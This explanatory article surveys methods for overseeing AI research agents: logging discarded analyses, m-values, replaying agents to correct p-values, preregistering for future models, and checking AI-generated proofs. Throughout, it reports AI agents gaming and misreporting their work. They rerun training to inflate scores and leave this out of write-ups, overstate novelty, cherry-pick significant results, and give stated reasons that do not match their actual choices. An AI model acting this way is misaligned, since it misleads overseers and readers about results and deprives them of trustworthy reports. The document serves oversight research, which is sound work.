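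The write-ups gave a better impression of the work than the transcripts did. When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion.

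Here the agents came up with the selection themselves, whereas in Luo and colleagues' experiment the systems' designers had given the selection step access to test scores. An overseer with the log could count the reruns even if the agent had not recorded its reasons for them, but Fable 5's comment makes an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Both agents barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed they had built on it. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, probably knew the human method from its training data. It searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, SDPO, and submitted a partial copy without mentioning where the idea came from.

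Rerunning for luck seems to be less common in some settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored 1,601 logs of Claude agents that were developing ways to make language models safer. They detected cheating in 2.4% of the logs and excluded those runs. One of the main types was resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since it is unclear how much their monitoring missed.

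Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method before seeing any results, and did not let them change the description afterwards. They also disclose that the best score was the highest of about 150 and is therefore biased upwards. This lets readers discount the score, which they could not do with only Sol's write-up.

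## Logging the analyses an AI agent tried and discarded

An overseer can count an agent's reruns to learn that it had several results to choose from, but also needs to see the discarded results to judge its choice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, published in July 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou made AI agents save every analysis they ran, then used the discarded analyses to measure how unusual a reported result was.

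### One hundred analyses behind each report

The agents worked on four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, and whether coffee is linked to health, social media to teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria to body weight. For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two short personas with opposing beliefs. For the immigration question, one persona describes a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other describes a scientist who thinks the opposite. Every persona ends with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none includes an instruction to look for a particular result.

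Twenty agents worked under each persona, 160 in all. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications, where a specification is one complete set of choices for a statistical analysis, covering the data, variables, model and test. The agents could see their earlier results, and after the tenth round each chose the result of one specification as its headline finding.

Most of the reports passed review, although agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. The AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, after another agent had repaired errors in the statistical tests. Three people with PhD-level statistical training checked each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary of the one reported specification. Their instructions were, sensibly, not to count the choice of a different measure, sample or model as a mistake. But under that rule an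 agent can pick the most convenient of 100 sound analyses and still pass.

In an earlier project, human research teams had stated their views on immigration and then analysed the same survey. Miao and colleagues compared their agents with 42 of these teams and found that the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with opposing views. The agents still disagreed according to persona after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years, which removes any real link to welfare attitudes.

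### Bias in exploring and bias in selecting

An agent's belief can affect both which analyses it tries and which it reports. Miao and colleagues separate these two effects by averaging the logged results in each round. They count growth in the gap between personas from round 1 to round 10 as exploration, and any further growth from the round 10 averages to the reported findings as selection.

Suppose two groups of agents analyse the tutoring data, one told that tutoring works and the other that it doesn't. With invented numbers, the average gain in marks might look like this:

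| | Believers | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 average | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 10 average | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Reported findings | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The gap was 0.5 in the first round. Exploration added 1.0 and selection added 2.5. This split is approximate because agents could choose their headline from any round, not only the tenth.

Someone with only the final reports can see the bottom row but can't tell how the gap of 4.0 arose. The final scripts wouldn't help either, because Miao and colleagues told each agent to omit the code for all specifications except the chosen one.

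Researchers can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent net arrivals). In the immigration logs, holding other choices constant, specifications that used flows had about five times the odds of finding that immigration raises support for welfare, while using stocks cut the odds by about nine-tenths. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had roughly twice the odds of using flows that anti-immigration agents had. Either measure looks reasonable in a single report, and the preference is visible only across many logged analyses.

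### The m-value

A p-value takes the analysis as fixed and allows for chance in the data. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, short for multiverse value, which takes the data as fixed and asks how often another reasonable analysis would give a result this extreme. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

The factor of two allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. A small m-value means few other analyses give a result like the reported one. If tutoring works and nearly every sensible analysis finds a similar gain, the p-value will be small and the m-value large.

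Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies. Their method instead has agents with opposing and neutral personas redo the analysis many times. It logs every specification, removes those that fail review, and uses the rest as a reference set.

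For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed. The middle 95% had z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) from −5.3 to 2.9. Values beyond about ±2 are significant at the usual level, so the same survey can support either a clearly negative effect or a clearly positive one. Each run cost about $1.68, and the whole reference set cost about $100. An overseer can reuse the set to assess every published claim on that question.

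### What 97 out of 100 means

Suppose an overseer has 100 logged specifications for the tutoring study, and the reported effect is larger than the effects from 97 of them. Three effects are at least as large, counting the reported one, so the upper share is 0.03. The m-value is double that, or 0.06. A reader who skipped the doubling might think the result fell below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The estimate is also rough. With K independent specifications and a smaller tail of p, its standard error is

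2 × √(p(1 − p)/K)

which here comes to 0.034. The true m-value could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.13. Specifications from a single agent aren't independent either, since each round builds on the last, so the real uncertainty is larger. Miao and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole runs instead of single specifications.

The overseer now knows that the reported analysis gives an unusually large effect for these data, and so has good reason to ask why the researcher chose it. That analysis might still be the best of the 100. For example, if pupils who joined the school late never received any tutoring, the 97 analyses with smaller effects might all have included those pupils and so underestimated a real gain.

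A large m-value proves little if the reference set comes from the agent under suspicion. An agent that explored only favourable specifications could log 100 large effects and report one from the middle. Its m-value would be close to 1 even though its exploration was severely biased. The Agentic Bootstrap therefore draws its reference set from other agents with opposing beliefs.

The m-value doesn't correct the p-value for the agent's search either, which is the purpose of the replays in *Inference after coding agents*.

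### Human teams against the agents' reference set

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, or about 121 analyses. The share was 40% among the teams' statistically significant analyses, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant ones. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

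That is one explanation, but people and agents may also analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had produced. The comparison also relies on z-statistics, and the human ones were used as the teams had reported them, while the agents' specifications had been reviewed and repaired. A team that underestimated its standard errors would get a large z-statistic and could fall in the extreme 5% without having selected anything.

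The result shows that the method can work without the original researchers' logs, since the human teams had not recorded everything they tried. An overseer with the data can spend about $100 to build a substitute for the logs, but it shows only what others might have found, not what the researchers ran or why they stopped.

### How far the agents and prompts matter

An m-value is relative to a reference set, so a different set could give a different result. Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with Codex in place of Claude Code. The two sets ranked the human analyses very similarly and agreed for 93% of them on whether the m-value was below 0.05. Most analyses were far from that threshold, which makes the 93% agreement less reassuring. The sets disagreed on about 63 analyses, compared with 121 that the original set had flagged. Changing the agent also doesn't test the prompts, which listed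 seven kinds of choice to vary and told agents to recall their perspective before every round. These instructions may have strengthened the effect of the personas.

A study with different instructions found much less bias on the same immigration question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt that gave them an anti-immigration belief. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates hardly changed. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from what they measured, since an average over every estimate can stay the same while an agent picks a more extreme one to report. But the agents' final verdicts didn't change much either, so the effect of prompting an agent with a belief probably depends on how the experimenters set up the task.

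An open instruction to cherry-pick had a different effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates in its logs barely changed. The number of Codex runs that declared it supported rose only from three to five out of 20.

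Under the cherry-picking prompt, Claude Code mostly stopped saying what would count as support. Two of its conclusions cited a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, compared with ten of 20 under the neutral prompt. An overseer with a log of only specifications and estimates would have missed nearly all of this bias. They would also need the prompt, the written conclusion, and the rule meant to connect the conclusion to the estimates.

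All of these logs existed because experimenters required them. Miao and colleagues' agents had to save exactly ten specifications per round in files with prescribed names. Those instructions would not prevent an agent from trying an eleventh specification and leaving it out, and a researcher who intends to cherry-pick has little reason to ask for the files.

### Choices that a fixed list leaves out

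A log kept honestly can still omit choices if it has no place to record them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows this with a large set of analyses. AI agents tested three hypotheses, including whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The agents worked under five personas, ranging from a sceptic to one told to find support for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in the report.

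An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It needed the transcripts because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected just over a fifth of runs under the sceptical, neutral and optimistic personas, and more than half under the two personas that asked for supporting evidence.

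The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical persona and the most determined one. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor's filter reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

Bertran and colleagues then sorted the agents' choices into a fixed list of categories. For one set of 207 football analyses, a third of the 1,120 items they extracted did not fit any category. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) instead built the list from the code of those same analyses. Their software uses language models to find each choice in a script, group equivalent choices, and identify forks, which are questions that analysts answered differently. It classifies two choices as belonging to different forks if a competent analyst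 could make both in one script.

The software found 317 forks in 204 of the agents' analyses and 19 by human teams. Only 17 were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of analyses reached them and the analysts were split. Bertran and colleagues' codebook had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often. The missing ones included searches for specifications outside the submitted code and commands that switched off all warnings, both of which an overseer would want to know about.

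Between 7% and 9% of the choices in the code did not appear in the accompanying report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the analyses. The number of forks also varied from about 281 to 317 when they repeated the grouping on identical input, although two complete builds agreed on every fork that more than ten analyses had reached. Charting the collection cost $804, much more than it cost to generate Miao and colleagues' reference set.

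The choice most closely associated with an analysis's verdict was how the analyst calculated standard errors. This is only a correlation, but it adds to the doubt about the human teams' z-statistics. It also suggests that a log should keep the script of every discarded analysis. An overseer could then look for a choice that nobody had expected to matter, which a form with boxes for only sample, outcome and controls would not record.

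Bertran and colleagues also suggest a way to test whether a published method omits anything important. They gave agents one human team's description of its football analysis and let them make any choices it didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices made little difference in that case. If the same test on the tutoring paper gave widely scattered results, the overseer would know that the paper had omitted a choice that matters.

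### Setting the alternatives before seeing their results

An overseer who wants to discredit the tutoring study could also cherry-pick, trying alternative analyses until enough of them failed and then presenting those as the fair comparison. Agents that build a reference set while looking at their own results may accidentally introduce a similar bias.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) avoids this by fixing the alternatives first. Its agents re-analysed 324 papers on 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a change in the law, that affect some companies and not others. One agent lists the choices behind a paper's main estimate. A second agent, the choice auditor, rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It would reject, for instance, an analysis that controlled for something the new law had itself changed. Before any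 agent estimates an alternative, the auditor picks the four to eight choices it considers most important, combines their acceptable options in every possible way, and sets the method of statistical testing.

The study had 62,409 specifications, with a median of 192 per paper. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 25% of specifications supported the claim, meaning that they gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. An average of 68% gave an effect in the published direction, regardless of p-value. For 50 of 306 claims, one choice decided whether the claim held, with support from at least half of the specifications under one option and at most a tenth under another.

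The 25% does not measure the share of finance research that is sound, because some of the apparent fragility probably comes from rebuilt data. The agents usually had to rebuild the data from current databases, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates even when they followed the papers' own methods. Where they found the authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18. Average support was 41% for the claims they could reproduce and 14% for the others.

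The reproduced claims were supported less often the more the analysis differed from the published one. The paper's own specification, with the auditor's choice of statistical test, supported the claim in 81% of cases. Changing one other choice reduced this to 64%, and changing three or more reduced it to 47%. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would authors who knew their data well and chose the most suitable analysis.

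A fixed grid can't include a choice that the first agent failed to list. The choice auditor also sometimes excluded an option used in the paper itself. Restoring those options raised average support in the affected papers only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions explain little of the low figure.

The agents also identified the choices that most threatened each claim, and found that authors hadn't mentioned 42% of them. Gao and Xiao don't conclude that a credible result must survive every alternative, since a real effect can lose significance with a noisier measure, for example. They warn that if referees expect results to pass every check, authors may report only the checks that pass.

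## Replaying an agent to measure how it selects results

A log of discarded analyses shows what an agent did with one set of data. But whether a p-value is valid also depends on what the agent would have done if the data had come out differently, and no log contains that. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich propose a way to measure it in *Inference after coding agents*, published in November 2026. They run the same agent on hundreds of altered versions of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. This is possible because an agent can start each run with no memory of the data it has already seen, which a human researcher can't do.

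### Significant findings in data with no effects

To measure how much agents select results, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment scheme, each with 2,000 participants. The scheme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after six or twelve months. The agents received the data, a codebook that fixed the basic statistical method, and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

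A test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of such trials. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 98%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. Luna also reported significance in 97% of 102 datasets from three published studies in which the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment.

The agents were partly open about this. The prompt told them to discuss the alternatives they had considered, and Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they ran. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the headline result. Among reports with a significant headline finding, only 7% to 25%, depending on the agent, gave the adjusted value in the opening.

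### Why counting the tests is not enough

The Bonferroni correction works if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data. Suppose the tutoring agent first plots the average marks, notices that tutored pupils did better in reading than in maths, and tests only reading. The log contains one test, so the correction changes nothing. But with slightly different data, the agent would have tested maths. If tutoring has no effect and the two tests are independent, an agent that always tests only the more promising subject gets a false positive 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²).

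The number of tests also changes with the data. In one of the paper's applications, on minimum wages, Sol counted 26 tests and applied the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Sol on parts of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests. A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might report on any version of the data. The replays turned up 129 of these, so Sol's list of 26 was too short to be valid. Correcting for 38 would already raise the p-value to 1.

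### The selection multiplier

The alternative is to correct only for how much the agent's choice depended on the results. Take one analysis, such as reading marks without the late joiners, and suppose that tutoring has no effect. If someone repeated the study many times, the analysis would give a p-value of u or less in a share u of the repeats, which is what makes it a valid p-value. An overseer needs the same share among only those repeats in which the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

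P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The first term on the right is u, so

corrected p-value = u × λ, where λ = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The selection multiplier λ is the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least as good as the reported one, divided by the agent's overall chance of choosing that analysis. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

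Suppose the tutoring analysis has a p-value of 0.03 and a multiplier of 2.42. In 10,000 repeats of a study with no effect, 300 would give a p-value of 0.03 or less. If the agent chooses this analysis in 10% of all repeats, it does so in 24.2% of those 300, or about 73. It chooses the analysis 1,000 times in total, so 7.3% of the published results would have a p-value this low by chance. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.073, which is no longer significant.

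Nobody can repeat the real study thousands of times, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples from the original data. They run the agent's final script on each one, which is cheap, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at or below the reported one. They then replay the agent on some subsamples from each group, with the original prompt. When a replayed agent has finished, it describes its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested, and compares them with the original agent's description. If a₁ is the share of matches in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the other, the corrected p-value is

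u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

The denominator is the overall chance of choosing the analysis, so this is the same formula as before.

In the simulated trials, testing with corrected p-values reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The median multiplier was 19, so a typical finding would have needed an original p-value below about 0.003 to remain significant. Some of the improvement came from a cautious default. The method treats a finding as not significant when no replay chooses the original analysis again, which happened for 19 of the 99 usable analyses.

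The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers gave the scheme a moderate effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the replay method. With a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%. A researcher who can commit to one analysis beforehand should therefore do so, and use replay only for studies where the agent has already searched.

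### Immigration and minimum wages

The first application used the same kind of survey data on immigration and welfare as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. An imaginary team that favours more open immigration asked Luna for "the most compelling finding" for a policy roundtable. Luna ran the same regression on six welfare questions, and all six estimates were negative. It led with the result that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123).

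Gunsilius and colleagues then replayed Luna 1,000 times, each time with 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of the 500 others. The formula gives

(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

This is 2.42 times the original p-value. Luna had selected on the results, but the finding stayed significant, so evidence of selection is not enough to reject a result.

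The prompt's political slant made little difference to which analysis Luna led with. Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 further runs on the full data, and in 11 of 20 when the imaginary team wanted less immigration. The finding's m-value was an unremarkable 0.23 because Luna's other analyses often gave similar results.

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the earlier persona experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the agents whose work passed review reported a significant result in the direction of their persona's beliefs. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. (The data file released with the earlier study assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but they found that correcting this changed the results little.) Although Luna ignored its personas, it found significance in 98% of trials with no effects. An overseer therefore can't assume that a bias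 measured in one model will appear in its successor, or that a model that resists one kind of pressure will resist others.

The second application used data from a 1994 study by the economists Card and Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agent was prompted for the "most statistically compelling finding" that it could justify. Luna estimated that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant.

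| Agent and data | Chose the same analysis, favourable subsamples | Chose the same analysis, other subsamples | Multiplier | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, immigration | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6-Luna, minimum wage | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra, minimum wage | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, minimum wage | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
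| Claude Sonnet 5.5, minimum wage | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The corrected value for Luna's minimum-wage finding is just under 0.05, but its upper confidence limit is 0.052, so the finding fails the replay test.

Much of the selection came from small decisions, such as whether to count managers as employees. Luna chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. Reading the analyses one at a time would not have revealed this, because an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound.

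By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result in 97% of replays, and the replays confirm that its choice did not depend on the p-value. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data made almost no difference. Yet the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

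### Stated reasons and actual causes

After the first regression in the immigration study, Luna's log described trying the other welfare questions as a "breadth check" and denied that the result had driven the decision. Later it chose the unemployment question because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The first comment may have been true of that step, but an overseer who relied on it would have concluded that the results had not influenced the choice. The replays support the second comment and also show how large the influence was, which neither comment does.

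Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A common test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model mentions using it. Reasoning models mention it less than 20% of the time, according to a 2025 result cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models justifying biased answers to ordinary questions too. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but still not reliably.

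A model can also give opposite reasons for the same facts. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Someone reading a single response would have seen a sensible financial argument.

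A report's wording may matter as much as the facts in it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), rewording a report reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, depending on the model. The models acknowledged the wording in only 20% to 68% of cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, so searching the text for the hint is a poor test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to reason faithfully when they need the written steps to solve the problem. This is somewhat reassuring for a long proof, but probably less so for choosing among six p-values, which a model can do without writing anything down.

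Requiring agents to log more reasons may not help much. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting can make a model's explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful. Logged reasons are still worth keeping as leads, as Fable 5's comment on its repeated training runs showed.

An overseer can test a model's stated reason by changing the thing it refers to and running the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. By contrast, three tools for reading a model's internal activity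 did not help an AI agent predict which changes would matter.

The same approach would work for the tutoring study. Suppose the agent says it dropped the late joiners because they had missed most of the sessions. The overseer could alter the marks so that dropping those pupils no longer helps the result, then replay the agent several times. If it usually keeps them, attendance was not the whole reason for dropping them.

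### What a replay needs from the record

A replay is only informative if the agent starts from the same position as the original. The record therefore has to include:

- the exact prompt and everything else the agent could read, such as the codebook, project instructions and notes saved from earlier sessions
- the model version and its settings, including how much reasoning it was set to do
- the software that ran the agent, its tools and its internet access
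- the original data, with a note of which rows belong together (in the immigration study, each subsample had to keep or drop all of a country's respondents)
- the final analysis, as a script that runs on other data

Small inconsistencies can spoil the test. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the subsample and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the codebook for each replay.

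The list does not include the discarded analyses, so an overseer could replay the tutoring agent even if the researcher had deleted all 19 of them. This makes replay useful where logs are incomplete. But the overseer has to know that the prompt and settings are the real ones. A researcher who told the agent to find a significant result could hand over a more innocent prompt, and the overseer would then measure the wrong agent's behaviour.

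### Where replay fails

The overseer needs access to the original model. If the provider has withdrawn it, a newer version is no substitute, as the persona experiment shows. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

Replay also takes a lot of computing. The minimum-wage study used 3,000 replays for one p-value, and in some experiments choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it. That much computing may be acceptable for a drug trial or a safety claim, but hardly for every regression in a journal.

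Some agents are too unpredictable to replay. If the prompt is only "find me something interesting", the agent may never choose the same analysis twice, and the overseer has nothing to count. The method also assumes that an agent selects on a small subsample much as it would on the full data. The theory requires subsamples that are a small fraction of the whole, but those in the immigration study contained 35% of the countries. More replays would not correct any resulting error.

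The calculation also depends on agents describing their own analyses accurately, a strong assumption that Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of those runs ended with a misleading report. In the minimum-wage study, a separate model judged whether analyses matched, but it compared the agents' descriptions, not their code.

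The largest gap in replay is that it misses selection by the researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues treat the prompt as fixed before anyone sees the data. If the researcher rewords the prompt after a disappointing result, replaying the final version will miss the effect of the earlier ones. Replay will also miss the selection if the researcher runs the agent 20 times and publishes the best session. To rule out both, an overseer needs a record of every session, including the unsuccessful ones.

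### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration deals with human selection of results by making researchers publish their plan before they collect data. It works less well when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can secretly try the plan on the model first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the method on current models, then registers the prompt, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The study uses the first eligible model released afterwards, so the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to it.

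Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, they compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

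Most hacks did not carry over to the next model. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 (73.9%) in the first task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the second. Following their own advice, Thomas and colleagues also registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

Most of these hacks were weak, however. In the diary task, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. Both fell well below that on the next model. In the published results, about a quarter of all usable runs in this task crossed the 53% line. Hacked combinations crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, so tuning a prompt to the old model gave almost no advantage on the new one. A false result could still appear by luck.

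A researcher could privately register many plans and publish only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this problem, and that registries already limit it. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. They also considered a researcher who registers either the combination that gives the strongest hack on the current model or the one that has worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these hacks.

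Researchers would still need to register even if they waited for a better model, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher free to search would find it. Waiting isn't a great burden, since the median wait was about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

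The evidence covers only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each. The protocol protects only the part of a study that the new model carries out. If a language model were marking the pupils' essays, the protocol would stop the tutoring researcher from adjusting the marking prompt until the scheme appeared to work, but a researcher who already had the marks could still choose reading over maths before registering the plan.

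## AI-generated mathematics: First Proof and OpenAI's 2026 releases

Replaying an agent hundreds of times is an expensive way to check its result. Mathematical proofs are cheaper to check because a computer can confirm that they are valid, no matter who wrote them or how many drafts failed first. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated proofs in 2026, many in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians still wanted to know which prompts the company had used, which problems its models had failed on, and how much the work had cost.

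### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Once a proof passes, an overseer can believe the formal statement without a provenance record. The proof is valid even if 499 other attempts failed, whereas a significant p-value may be due to chance if it was one of 20 analyses.

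The formal statement may still differ from the original problem. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean sets 3 − 5 to 0, and (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Someone who carelessly translated a conjecture about subtraction could end up with a valid proof that the formal version is false, even if the original is true. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original.

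Comparing a formal statement with the result it is meant to express is easiest when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. One of OpenAI's October results is that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) concludes that this leaves little room for rigging. A specialist would need much longer to compare a statement that required twenty new definitions, because a mistake in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

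The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a Lean-checked proof that it can. The official problem has four versions, and the proof covers the two that allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. That resolves the prize problem, but a reader who knew only the headline might think the proof applied to a fluid with no outside force.

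Even when a Lean file formalizes the right statement, it can't show whether a person supplied the key idea, how many other problems the model failed on, what the work cost, or whose earlier papers the proof drew on. An overseer needs those facts when a company uses a theorem as evidence of what its model can do.

### The first batch of First Proof

First Proof is a project by academic mathematicians to test AI systems on research problems. For its first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten statements that had come up in their own research. They had proved all ten but hadn't published the proofs, so no model could find the answers online. Anyone could work on the problems for a week. The organisers didn't enforce rules about human help or grade the answers.

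OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed its answer to problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. The company described its supervision of the model as limited. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they published "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

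Reporting only the successful proof from several attempts misleads readers about the model's ability, but not about whether the theorem is true. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has about a two-thirds chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. It also matters who picked out the correct proof, because a model that needs an expert to do this is less useful than one that can do it alone.

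The model was also still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, problem 6 later, and problem 4 two days after that. The answers therefore came from several versions of the model, and a good record would show which version produced each one.

OpenAI added an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". The Stack reports that the researchers hadn't kept clear records of the transcripts, so OpenAI probably had little choice. Simulated prompts can illustrate the kind of help people gave, but not how often they gave it or whether one hint was decisive. The Stack also reports that OpenAI later found a technique that would give similar results without human help, but had tested it on only one proof. Success on all ten would have shown that the model could produce such proofs alone, but not how much help it had received that week.

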